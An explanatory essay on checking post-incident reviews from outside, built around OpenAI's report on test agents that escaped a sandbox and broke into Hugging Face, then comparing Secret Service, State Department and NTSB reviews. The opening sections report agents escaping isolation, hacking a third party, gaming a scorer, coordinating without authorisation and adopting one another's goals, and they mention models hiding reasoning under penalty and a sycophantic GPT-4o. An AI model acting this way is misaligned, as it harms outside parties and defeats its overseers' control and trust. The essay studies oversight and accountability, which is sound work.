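# Can outsiders verify post-incident reviews of AI failures?

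## What a post-incident review claims, and what checking it means

A post-incident review is an organisation's analysis of what went wrong in its own work, why it happened, and what should change. Armies and fire services tend to call it an after-action review, and software companies a post-mortem. The organisation that had the incident usually writes the review from records it holds and decides how much to publish. The people who can best explain a failure therefore often have the most to lose by doing so, and an outsider has to work out which parts of their explanation anyone else could check.

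On 26 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a post-incident review, its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. During tests in July, AI systems that should have stayed inside an isolated computing environment had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The review ran to 37 pages, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In that analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated that they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI also wrote that outside advisers, including the security company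 CrowdStrike, had helped to validate key findings, but that is itself a claim in OpenAI's report.

### The AI terms

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal largely by itself. It works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and chooses each step based on the last. This is roughly the definition in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from British and American government institutes, METR and several other research bodies. The guide uses "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates. A transcript is one kind of log, the stored record of one agent's run, with its instructions, its reasoning, its actions and the results that came back.

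The reasoning in a transcript, or chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts or answers. Investigators read it, with some caution, for clues to why an agent did something. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

Developers test agents in a test environment, or sandbox, which is an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent's code can do and whether it can reach anything outside. A program called an automated scorer, or grader, decides whether the agent passed. The July tests used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the string, but many of the agents acted as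 if it did.

### Notification, review and investigation

People use "incident report" for several different documents. An incident notification is the first short notice to an authority that an incident has occurred, sent before any analysis. Under EU cybersecurity law, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets it out, an early warning is due within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month. The legal text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* requires the 72-hour notification to include an initial assessment of severity and impact, but the likely root cause and the measures taken against it need not appear until the final report. The early warning therefore fits the definition of a notification given here, and the final report is a post-incident review written for a regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows more time. According to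 a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, developers must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Readers should expect early notices to contain mistakes. In its first public post on the break-in, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) offered "preliminary findings" and attributed the activity partly to a "pre-release model". A week later it added that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Outsiders can compare two dated versions of a claim like this to see what changed, though such a revision is not a sign of bad faith.

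In an independent investigation, the organisation under review does not control the questions, the evidence or the conclusions. Few inquiries meet all three conditions. Wijk and colleagues reached their own conclusions, but their work was only partly independent because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and supplied the data. Hiring a consultant to check a draft is even less independent, because the organisation still decides what the consultant examines and what the public reads.

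### Five kinds of claim

A review can contain five kinds of statement, and each kind takes different evidence to disprove. OpenAI's report contains all five.

Some claims state what happened and how far it reached. OpenAI wrote that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's "workers", the server processes that handle datasets. Someone with a second set of logs could show that count to be wrong. Negative findings are harder to check. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of any internal system running a software image that the agents had tampered with. The strength of that finding depends on where its staff looked and what the logs there would have captured.

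Claims about the order of events establish who could have known what, and when. OpenAI dated one alert from its security monitoring to 27 June, the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, and the alert that set off its main response to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. By those dates, OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the compromise began. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focused on that gap. If the first alert had come on 14 July, with the other facts unchanged, the timeline would have shown slow detection but no missed chance to prevent the break-in.

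Claims about why an incident happened are the hardest to test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, names four patterns: cheating to raise a score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting goals from one another. As evidence for the second, it reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. The association is strong, but it does not by itself establish how much of the behaviour the impossible tasks caused, because agents with solvable tasks may have finished before they came across the board.

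A model's motive is also hard to establish. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone cannot show that a model has aims its developer did not intend, and that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. Sometimes even the developer does not know the cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI could say only that a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part".

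Reviews also contain claims about what people decided, including decisions to change nothing. After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software store, Artifactory, as a message board. Staff on call advised that stopping the run "was not required", but OpenAI's account of that day doesn't give the reasoning behind the advice. An outsider would want a rationale record, a written statement of why someone made a decision, but decisions to leave things alone are the least likely to produce one. GAO's *Secret Service* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, reports that the US Secret Service updated its protection policies after 25 of 83 security incidents and had no rule requiring staff to record why an incident called for no update.

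A review also covers the remedy and whether anyone carried it out. The verb tense in this part affects whether a claim can be checked. OpenAI wrote that it had removed Artifactory from the research environment where the tests ran, which an inspector with access could confirm in an afternoon. It also wrote that it was "building toward" monitoring that could shut down severe incidents automatically, but it gave no date or specification, so no inspection could find that statement false.

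### Four checks

Verifying a review means checking four things, and passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. The evidence must be authentic, meaning that the records are what their holder says they are and nobody has altered them. It must also be complete, covering everything relevant to the claim. The conclusions must follow from the evidence. Finally, the organisation must have made the changes it promised.

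Authenticity and completeness are easy to confuse because both concern the state of the records. For both the message board and the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues asked separately how much of the agents' activity the data captured and whether the agents could have edited or faked any of it. Ordinary good practice can also make records less complete. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, analysts filter out unfinished runs before starting their analysis, which is sensible when measuring how well a model performs, but after an incident an unfinished run may be the one that matters.

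Whether a review's conclusions follow from the evidence depends partly on how the reviewers searched it. To find out how often models had refused to carry out a task, Dubois and colleagues first searched the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". They found a few cases, but reading by hand then showed that models refused in many other words. Even an accurate count of the keyword matches would therefore have described the logs poorly. GAO's auditors must obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis" for their conclusions. A company writing about itself has no such obligation unless a law or contract creates one.

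A review can pass one check and fail another, as an invented case shows. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent pays some invoices twice. In its review, the wholesaler says that the agent made twelve duplicate payments, that a wrong date in a supplier's file caused them, and that the finance team has since installed a block on duplicates. An outside auditor compares the agent's transcript with the bank statement. All twelve payments match to the penny, and the auditor finds no sign of editing, so the transcript passes the check for authenticity.

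The bank's statement, however, lists seventeen duplicate payments. A second agent had been working from the same account, and nobody had handed over its transcript, so the evidence was genuine but incomplete. The stated cause is also wrong, because the transcript shows that the same wrong date was in the file the previous Friday, when the agent paid each invoice once. Finally, the auditor submits a duplicate invoice as a test, and the block stops it. The wholesaler kept its promise, even though it had undercounted the duplicate payments and misexplained them. It could just as easily have provided full records and diagnosed the cause correctly, but never switched on the block.

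### Who is outside, and what they can get

An outside party is anyone from outside the organisation under review who tries to check its account. The public has the least information, since it sees only what the organisation publishes and what reporters find. Ezell and colleagues observe that existing reporting on AI incidents relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history. A member of the public can still check whether a review contradicts itself and compare it with earlier statements.

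Victims have their own records. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on Hugging Face's technical post-mortem of the break-in. Adrien Carreira, one of the people behind the post-mortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's logs are good evidence of what the agent did on the company's servers, but only indirect evidence of what it was trying to do, because OpenAI had the chain of thought.

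Invited researchers may see that material, subject to their terms of access, the agreement that sets what they may ask, see and publish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants wider terms that let outside experts run the models involved and analyse training data.

A regulator normally receives the report that the law prescribes. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's AI code requires that report to include a timeline, the chain of events, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. All of this is the developer's account. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what a developer should put in an incident report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request. A regulator that gets only the report is not much better placed to check it than a well-informed reader.

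Auditors can check a review's account against policies, internal files and interviews, but they may have to wait for access even when they have a right to it. FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, reported that an inspector general auditing the Secret Service waited more than 130 days for access to some of the agency's systems, which limited the analysis. Legislatures can question people at different levels of an organisation. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, Secret Service executives told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that there had been no formal process for requesting or denying assets, and agents said they had no way of knowing whether unanswered requests would produce any support.

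A claim is verifiable if an outside party can obtain evidence that could show it to be false, so whether it is verifiable depends on who is checking. Hugging Face could check the figure of 41 workers against its own logs, but it could not learn from its servers why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June.

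## Decisions nobody wrote down: the Secret Service

OpenAI's on-call staff may have had good reasons for letting a test run continue on 27 June, but outsiders cannot judge those reasons because the company has not published them and may never have recorded them. The US Secret Service, which protects the president and other senior figures, has a similar gap in its records. Government auditors have counted the cases, and some are ten years old, so outsiders can also see what happened afterwards.

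### How the Secret Service reviews an incident

The Secret Service calls a security incident an "unusual protective event", meaning something that interrupts its normal protective work. Examples include a break-in at a guarded building, a bomb threat, and a person disrupting a speech.

GAO describes the review procedure, which comes from a policy dated 15 May 2026. Within seven calendar days of an incident, staff must fill in a standard form, stating among other things whether the agency made an immediate change to its protection policies, meaning a change within those seven days. The Office of Protective Operations, which runs protective work and manages the policies for it, then reviews all the information on file to identify operational deficiencies and ways to reduce the risk, which may include changing a policy. At least once a year, the agency must also check its incidents to make sure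 that staff have reviewed and kept the documentation.

A newer group, the Protective Readiness section, has a broader task. The Secret Service set it up in 2025, and guidance from February 2026 calls for it to review incidents continuously for recurring problems. This is a sensible addition, since a single form can't show a pattern that builds up over several years.

Neither the policy nor the guidance requires staff to explain a decision to change nothing, so an official can record only that no policy changed. Whoever carries out the annual or continuous review will then know what the official decided but have to guess why.

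### What the auditors counted

GAO's audit ran from June 2025 to September 2026. The auditors obtained the Secret Service's documentation of unusual protective events for fiscal years 2015 to 2025 and checked whether staff had recorded their reasons when they left protection policies unchanged. The agency had changed its policies in response to 25 of the 83 incidents. GAO concluded that the agency had not documented why it left its policies unchanged after the other 58, or 70%.

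Officials told the auditors that certain incidents had needed no immediate change because staff had found no operational deficiency, the measures taken at the time had worked, and the incident had neither harmed a protected person nor disrupted an event. These reasons describe a whole class of incidents, so an auditor cannot test them against any one case. The lack of harm is also a weak reason for leaving a policy alone. Reviewers who act only after someone is hurt will learn nothing from near misses, which are events that caused no harm but foreseeably could have.

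The count depends on the agency's own filing, as the footnotes show. Officials had identified 84 incidents but at first could not find the forms for four of them. Those four took place in fiscal years 2018 and 2024, at the White House Complex and at a protected location in Nashville used by Donald Trump, who was then out of office. Staff later found three of the forms but could not explain what had happened to the fourth, so GAO left that incident out. In April 2026 officials told the auditors that they were developing a better way to take in and process incident records.

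One missing form in 84 is a small loss. A larger uncertainty is that the Secret Service itself supplied the list of 84. If staff had failed to class something as an unusual protective event, it would not have been on the list, and the auditors would not have known to ask for a form.

A note to GAO's chart suggests that the figure of 25 counts only incidents that led to a change within seven days. If so, an incident that led the agency to rewrite a policy two months later would be among the 58. The share of incidents that eventually led to a change may therefore be higher than 30%, but the forms don't show whether it is.

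### Three drone incidents and the Butler shooting

GAO's main example concerns drones. In December 2015 a drone accidentally touched Barack Obama's motorcade as he returned from a golf outing in Hawaii. In May 2016 someone flew a drone about 200 feet above the crowd at a San Jose rally for Bernie Sanders, then a presidential candidate. In January 2021 Secret Service staff saw several drones at the presidential inauguration shortly before Joe Biden arrived, and did not immediately realise that the drones belonged to US Customs and Border Protection and had permission to be there.

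After the third incident, the Secret Service immediately changed its policy to clarify which of its own staff had lead responsibility for countermeasures against drones. It did not change its policies to deal with civilians who fly drones after any of the three incidents, and it did not record why.

On 13 July 2024 a gunman flew a drone for about 11 minutes over the crowd at a Trump rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. According to GAO, this helped him choose his position. He later opened fire, wounding Trump and two other people and killing a man in the crowd.

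GAO argues that written reasons from 2015, 2016 and 2021 would have been available to the agency's annual reviews, "potentially illustrating the emerging trend" before the attack. Nathan Tranquilli, the acting GAO director who signed the audit, called the drone cases a "compelling example" in an interview with the Associated Press (Bedayn, 2026, *GAO finds Secret Service left drone threats unaddressed before Trump assassination attempt*). They are a compelling example of missing reasons, but much weaker evidence that written reasons would have led the agency to anticipate the Butler attack, and GAO itself says only that they would "potentially" have shown the trend.

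The agency had documented all three incidents, so a reviewer who read the files together could have seen that drones kept appearing, even without a written rationale. The trend was also weak, since one drone had hit the motorcade by accident and the ones at the inauguration were the government's own.

A new policy also might not have made a difference at Butler. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service's parent department, found that staff failed to detect the gunman's drone because their equipment malfunctioned and its operator had too little training, according to Dagens' *Watchdog blasts Secret Service after Trump attack chaos*. GAO had earlier found that the people securing the rally did not consult the Secret Service's policies because they were too broad to show who should do what. Those people might not have read a better policy on civilian drones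 either.

GAO recommends that staff record their reasons whenever they decide that an incident does not warrant a policy change. But staff did change a policy after the 2021 inauguration, so on a literal reading they would not have had to explain why they ignored civilian drones. To close this gap, the rule would have to apply to each hazard an incident reveals, since the agency may act on only one of several.

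### What an outsider can learn from a blank

Written reasons are worth having whether or not they would have prevented the Butler shooting. If an auditor opens the file on the San Jose drone and finds no policy change and no explanation, they can't tell why nothing changed. Staff may have studied the threat from civilian drones, compared it with the cost of countermeasures and reasonably decided to wait. They may have studied it badly, for instance by assuming that no attacker would use a hobbyist's drone for scouting. Or the question may never have come up.

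The rules allowed staff to leave out their reasons in all of these cases, so the file would look the same each time. An auditor who thought the three explanations equally likely before reading it should still think so afterward. "We considered this and decided that no change was needed" is not a verifiable claim in the previous section's sense, because the auditor cannot obtain any evidence that would show it to be false.

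When staff are required to record their reasons, a missing reason is a breach of the rules and makes it more likely that nobody considered the question. A recorded reason gives the auditor a dated statement, made before anyone knew how things would turn out, to compare with what staff knew at the time. Secret Service officials acknowledged to GAO that a written rationale could be important for showing that staff had fully reviewed an incident and had deliberately left the policy alone based on an assessment of risk.

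An auditor could ask the people involved. The DHS inspector general tried this with an older case and reported the results in *The Secret Service Did Not Identify Best Practices and Lessons Learned* (2015).

On the evening of 11 November 2011, a man fired an assault rifle at the White House from Constitution Avenue and hit the building at least eight times. Witnesses described what sounded like a dispute between two drivers, and within about an hour the Secret Service had handed the investigation to the Park Police. One officer at the White House had heard debris falling, but the officers who knew did not tell a supervisor. Four days later, a member of the household staff found a bullet hole in a window. The Secret Service never held a formal after-action review.

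The inspectors started work in January 2015, more than three years after the shooting. The officials who could have ordered a formal review in 2011 no longer worked at the agency, so the inspectors could not interview them. Many of the staff who remained could not recall details. Most of those interviewed believed the shooting had merited a formal review. Some did not know why none had taken place, and others thought one had.

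That last group shows the risk of reconstructing a decision from memory. They had no obvious reason to invent a review, yet they remembered one that had not happened. Someone asked today about the San Jose drone would also know what a drone was later used for at Butler, and would have a strong reason to remember taking the matter seriously.

Other parts of the 2011 response were easier to check. DHS OIG used radio recordings, incident reports and files from the criminal investigation to establish that officers reached the gunman's crashed car within five minutes of the shooting and identified him as one of its owners within thirty. But the recordings lacked some of the original transmissions, and the inspectors could not find out why.

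### Money spent without a written reason

Decisions to act can be just as hard to check. After the 2011 shooting, the Secret Service redirected $17.4 million in its 2012 budget and asked for another $14.3 million for 2014. It planted trees, installed cameras and more ballistic glass, and paid overtime for extra patrols. An inspector could have confirmed all of this by walking around the building. But the inspectors could not find a detailed explanation of why the agency had chosen these measures over others.

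The DHS OIG inspectors concluded that there was too little documented information "for anyone to verify" whether the agency had spent the money efficiently and effectively. The Secret Service objected that the inspectors lacked the evidence to conclude this. The inspectors replied that the shortage of documents was the problem they were reporting. The inspectors had the stronger argument, because they had claimed only that the agency could not show it had spent the money well, and a lack of records is good evidence for that. But the objection shows how an organisation can benefit from keeping poor records, since it can answer any specific criticism by saying that the critic has no proof.

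In a written response quoted in Federal News Network's *Secret Service, DHS IG exchange barbs over handling of 2011 shooting incident*, Joseph Clancy, then the agency's director, called the findings flawed and out of date, and said that the agency had changed many of its procedures since 2011. Some of that was fair, because by the time of the report the Secret Service had carried out 19 "Mission Assurance Inquiries", a newer kind of internal review, and it now searched the White House grounds for damage after gunfire nearby.

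The Secret Service also told the inspectors that it was finalising a more formal after-action process for unusual protective events and expected to have it in place by the end of 2015. The drone touched Obama's motorcade in Hawaii that December. More than ten years later, GAO found that the agency's incident policy still did not require staff to explain their reasons when they made no changes after an incident.

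### Would a required reason be worth reading?

An obvious objection to GAO's recommendation is that staff will write boilerplate. A busy official with seven days to complete a form can type "no operational deficiency identified." The auditor learns nothing from that entry, but it satisfies the rule and lets the agency say that it documents its decisions.

The agency's own records give some support to this worry. There was little documentation for the spending after 2011, and most of it referred only in general terms to making the Secret Service more visible or reducing lines of sight to the White House. The inspectors could not judge the spending from these written reasons.

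The Secret Service also requires its offices to record one kind of decision to change nothing. They must review each protection policy within four years of issuing it. If an office finds no changes necessary, it must renew the policy with a memorandum in set wording, so a reader learns that someone renewed the policy but not what they considered.

Yet the four-year rule has helped outsiders. Because it requires the agency to update or renew its policies, GAO could establish that eight of the 22 on planning protective visits were overdue, including one dated July 2001. Officials said they could not always find people to do the work. GAO could not list failures in the same way for the 58 incidents, because leaving out the reasons broke no rule. Even with a purely formal requirement, an outsider can tell that a review is missing, but not whether a completed review was any good.

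An auditor can check a recorded reason only if it is specific enough to be wrong. For the San Jose drone, a hypothetical entry could go further than "no deficiency identified". It could say that staff made no change because the drone carried no payload and police had found its owner within ten minutes, and that they would reconsider if another unidentified drone appeared at a major outdoor event. An auditor could check the payload and the ten minutes against police records. In January 2021, staff saw drones at the inauguration that they did not at first recognise. That would have met the condition for reconsidering, and the auditor could ask whether anyone had gone back to the earlier decision.

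The Secret Service had fifty-eight incidents over eleven fiscal years, or about five a year, so volume is a weaker excuse for not writing explanations than it might be elsewhere. The auditor would also notice if all five explanations in a year were the same.

A written reason may still not be the real one. Staff who left a policy alone because they had no money to change it might write that the risk was low. The record would show what they were willing to say at the time, and the auditor would have to check it against budgets, emails and interviews. Whether a similar duty would work for AI developers depends partly on what other records they keep, which is covered in a later section.

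### What the department promised

The Department of Homeland Security agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations to the Secret Service, including the one on written reasons. It said the Secret Service would revise its policy to require that the "remedial activities" section of incident after-action reports explain why an incident does not warrant a policy change, when that is the conclusion. GAO replied that this "could address the intent" of its recommendation.

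That reply is cautious, and the department may have promised less than GAO asked for. GAO wanted the reasons recorded in the standard form, which staff must complete after every unusual protective event. The department promised to put them in after-action reports. If those are separate documents written only after more serious incidents, the new rule could miss minor ones, perhaps including incidents like the two involving civilian drones before Butler, in which no one was hurt. The wording of the revised policy will show whether this matters.

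An undated summary by Legis1, a site that covers Congress, lists all four of the audit's recommendations as open, including one addressed to the State Department. "Open" can mean that a plan is in progress or that nothing has been done. The audit came out on 3 September 2026, so it would be unreasonable to treat a recommendation still open in early October as a broken promise.

### What outside reviewers of Butler could obtain

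The Butler shooting drew much closer scrutiny than any of the 58 incidents. A July 2025 GAO report set out when Secret Service personnel had obtained threat information that they did not pass on to the people securing the site. Ten days before the rally, senior officials had received classified intelligence about a threat to Trump's life, according to FEDagent's *Butler One Year Later*. The public could not have discovered this for itself. The auditors did not need a rationale record to establish it, because they could follow the information from one official to the next.

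The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee obtained internal rules as well as testimony. An addendum to its work on Butler cites Secret Service policies by number, including one that requires the leader of a counter-sniper team to assess long-range threats and explain in detail how the team will cover a site. An investigator who knows of such a rule can ask for the assessment and compare it with what the team did, but has less to ask for when no rule requires a document.

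The inspector general's report, published in the summer of 2026, describes a decision for which the evidence seems to be largely one participant's memory. *Strange Findings*, an article on the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes the relevant passages. The day before the rally, an agent helping plan site security proposed parking trucks between the stage and the building complex from which the gunman later fired. She told the inspectors that Trump's staff refused because the trucks would be too close to his press shot. She then proposed a nearby spot where the trucks would block a different line of sight, and his staff agreed. She did not tell her supervisors that the first line of sight would remain open.

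This account may well be accurate. It hardly flatters the agent who gave it, which is some reason to believe her. But a note written on 12 July 2024, before the shooting, would have let the inspectors check her account, and if a supervisor had read it that day, somebody might have moved the trucks. The inspector general recommended a process for documenting open lines of sight and the approval of plans to deal with them before an event. In February 2026 the Secret Service supplied evidence of a new process, but the inspector general was not fully satisfied with it.

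Reviewers also have to establish whether the agency has carried out their recommendations. In a one-year update, the Secret Service (2025) counted 46 recommendations from congressional oversight bodies. By its own count, it had implemented 21 and was working on 16, and the other nine were for other organisations. GAO separately tracks the eight recommendations in its Butler report, and by July 2026 it judged that the Secret Service had fully implemented three, partly addressed four and taken no steps on one. Such tracking can go on for years. In November 2021 GAO was still reporting on the agency's progress with the recommendations of an earlier expert panel, the Protective Mission Panel.

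### The Correspondents' Dinner

On 25 April 2026 a man armed with a shotgun, a handgun and knives ran past a Secret Service checkpoint at the Washington Hilton, where Trump was attending the White House Correspondents' Dinner. Officers stopped him before he reached the ballroom. The agency began an after-action review, as its procedures require after any attack on a person it protects. Officials briefed on those procedures said the review would examine the planning, staff deployment and response step by step (Margolin, 2026, *Secret Service security review underway to examine possible lapses*). The Secret Service declined to comment on the review.

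Other officials judged the security without waiting for a review. Perez and Holmes (2026) reported in *Suspected gunman at White House Correspondents’ Dinner raises questions about event’s security* that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the response "a massive security success story" the day after the attack. Another federal law enforcement official told them that the man should have been stopped before he got into the lobby area. The two views are compatible, since security staff can respond well to a breach that better planning would have prevented. A review should therefore assess the planning and the response separately.

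Outsiders have been able to check some of the response. Fox 5 DC's *Security questions emerge after WHCD shooting* reported that Trump and members of his cabinet were moved to safety "within seconds". According to CNA's *Shooting at White House Correspondents' Dinner prompts scrutiny of Trump security arrangements*, Reuters analysed video and audio from the room and found that Trump left the stage just over 30 seconds after the last shots, but that the secretary of state and the Pentagon chief took around 150 seconds to leave. Anyone with the same recordings could repeat the analysis.

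Guests needed only a ticket to enter the hotel, and passed through metal detectors further in. The suspect had taken a room there in the days before the dinner. Some Secret Service officials had also been reluctant to let the president and vice president attend events together away from the White House, Perez and Holmes reported, but both were in the ballroom. Somebody must have decided in the planning where to put the metal detectors and whether both men could attend, perhaps for good reasons. The White House press secretary said that changes would be discussed in private, so as not to help future attackers. That is a fair reason to keep details of security from the public, but the agency could still show them to an inspector general or a committee of Congress. The agency's director, Sean Curran, did brief members of Congress, but a week after the attack the authorities had not clearly explained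 what had happened, according to Hindustan Times' *He rescued Trump from one assassination attempt*. No public version of the after-action review appears to have come out by early October 2026.

### Attacks on diplomatic posts

The Omnibus Diplomatic Security and Antiterrorism Act of 1986 generally required the secretary of state to convene an Accountability Review Board when a security incident at a US mission abroad caused death, serious injury or significant damage. The board could summon witnesses, and it had to make written findings on whether the post's security procedures were adequate and whether staff had followed them. The secretary then had 90 days to report to Congress on each of the board's recommendations and what the department had done about it, so a decision to ignore a recommendation would appear in that report.

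The boards were only partly independent, because the secretary appointed four of their five members. They also dealt with individual incidents, and a department can review attacks diligently while neglecting routine work. GAO found in 2026 that the State Department's Diplomatic Security Service had not updated two of its main protection policies since the spring of 2019, although the department requires annual updates.

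In December 2022 Congress replaced the boards with Security Review Committees. A committee must still give a full account of what happened, but its members now include the assistant secretary of state for diplomatic security, who runs the bureau responsible for protecting the post.

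## Investigators with legal powers: aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

American air accident investigators are more independent of the people they investigate than the State Department's review committees are. They don't work for the airline, the manufacturer or the aviation regulator, and they can demand evidence from all three. At American nuclear plants, the operator writes the review and government inspectors check it against the operator's files. In cybersecurity, the US had a board of experts that reviewed major intrusions but could not compel anyone to give it evidence.

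### How air accident investigations work

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets international standards for investigating air accidents. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each appoint a representative, and so can the airline's home country. Investigators get unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders, but cockpit recordings and witness statements have special protection against disclosure (see the next section). The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, so investigators do not assign blame or legal liability. The lead country sends its draft report to the other countries for comment, then publishes a final version.

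In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. Airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, including some near misses, such as when an aircraft strays onto a runway and another must act at once to avoid a collision. Regulations specify which events must be reported, so an airline may not omit one because it considers the event minor.

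The NTSB can inspect sites and records and subpoena documents and witnesses. It cannot fine a company that obstructs it (ABC News, *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation*).

The agency also needs expertise it lacks, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". Their staff help to gather facts, but only the NTSB analyses them, decides the probable cause and issues safety recommendations, as the NTSB (2024) reminded Boeing in a letter.

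A manufacturer could steer the fact-finding in its own favour. Having several parties with conflicting interests reduces this risk. In the door plug case described below, the parties included Boeing, its fuselage supplier, the airline, the FAA and three unions, and most of them had some reason to object if another party's account was wrong.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

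Investigators didn't need Boeing's records to establish the most important fact, which was that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when it moved. They recovered the plug from the ground. If the bolts had been in place, they would have damaged the edges of their holes as the plug tore free, but the holes had no such damage, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

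The investigators needed evidence from the factory to explain why the bolts were missing. In September 2023, staff at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, had found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Someone took out the bolts and opened the plug so that contractors for Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, could replace the rivets. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which lists what has been taken apart, how to restore it and which inspections it then needs. Boeing searched its systems and found no sign that anyone had created one. Its quality inspectors therefore had no notice that the plug needed checking, and nobody inspected it after it was shut.

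The NTSB rebuilt the timeline from emails, text messages, photographs, timecards, badge records and a messaging system that staff used to follow up on unfinished work. On 17 September, someone wrote in that system that any removal would need a record first. The next morning, someone wrote there that a mechanic was opening the door. At about 18:39 on 19 September, workers discussing how to refit the cabin interior texted each other a photograph of the plug, which was shut with the bolts missing from all three visible positions.

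Other evidence showed that the plug was still open at 17:09 that day, so the investigators could time its closing to within 90 minutes, but they could not find out who had closed it. They interviewed 17 people from the production line and took statements from others, and nobody said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. The door team's manager, who was on medical leave during the interviews, later said he did not remember asking for it to be opened. Security video might have shown who was involved, but Boeing kept its recordings for only 30 days, and the relevant ones had expired about 11 weeks before the accident.

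Some of the paperwork that did exist was wrong. A contract mechanic for Spirit recorded that he had replaced the five rivets, but someone had only painted over them. Spirit said he had confused the plane with another. Boeing's quality staff noted the error the same day. Two weeks later, a Boeing inspector gave final approval to the work order covering the rivets. She told the NTSB that she had checked that each step had a sign-off but had not looked at the aircraft.

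A search of Boeing's manufacturing records found 62 documented occasions since 2018 on which staff had opened or removed a door plug and had created a removal record every time. This is weaker evidence of good practice than it sounds, because the search would have missed any plugs that workers had opened without paperwork and then bolted back in place.

The NTSB could explain the accident without the name of the person responsible. It had Boeing's instructions for removing parts, which ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions to creating a record than reasons for creating one. Boeing had substantively revised the instructions 11 times in ten years. They had also come up in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023, nine of which Boeing had disclosed to the FAA. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and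 oversight, and that ineffective FAA surveillance had contributed. An investigator employed by the FAA might have found it harder to criticize the agency's surveillance.

The FAA had accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, and Boeing had carried them out, but staff kept removing parts without the required records. A regulator who checked only whether Boeing had carried out the actions would have found each one complete. Verifying that a remedy works also requires checking later whether the problem has stopped.

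The investigators also lost evidence from the cockpit. The aircraft's voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. Alaska Airlines told its pilots to cut the recorder's power after an accident where possible, but nobody did so in time. The earliest surviving audio began about an hour and 20 minutes after the plug blew out. Without the earlier recording, the NTSB could not work out why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to reach each other over the intercom. It counted more than 20 investigations since 2018 hampered by overwritten recordings.

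In June 2024, before the investigation was over, Boeing gave reporters its own explanation. Elizabeth Lund, its senior vice president for quality, said "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. Parties to an investigation may not release investigative information without the NTSB's approval. The NTSB complained in a letter that part of what Boeing had disclosed was either inaccurate or unknown to the investigators. It cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and announced that it would subpoena company witnesses for a public hearing in August. At the hearing, after questions about the timeline, Lund agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug on 19 September.

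If Boeing had been the only investigator, its first account might have remained the accepted one. The episode also shows a weakness in the party system, since Boeing had evidently not told the investigators everything it was willing to tell the press.

The final report made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes a verdict on each response, such as "Open—Unacceptable Response". Some recommendations stay unresolved for decades. For example, the NTSB has urged the FAA since 1990 to require child seats for passengers under two, and the FAA has consistently declined. The NTSB had more success with its 2018 call for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders, which Congress required in 2024 on new airliners within one year and on existing ones within six.

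### Nuclear plants that report on themselves

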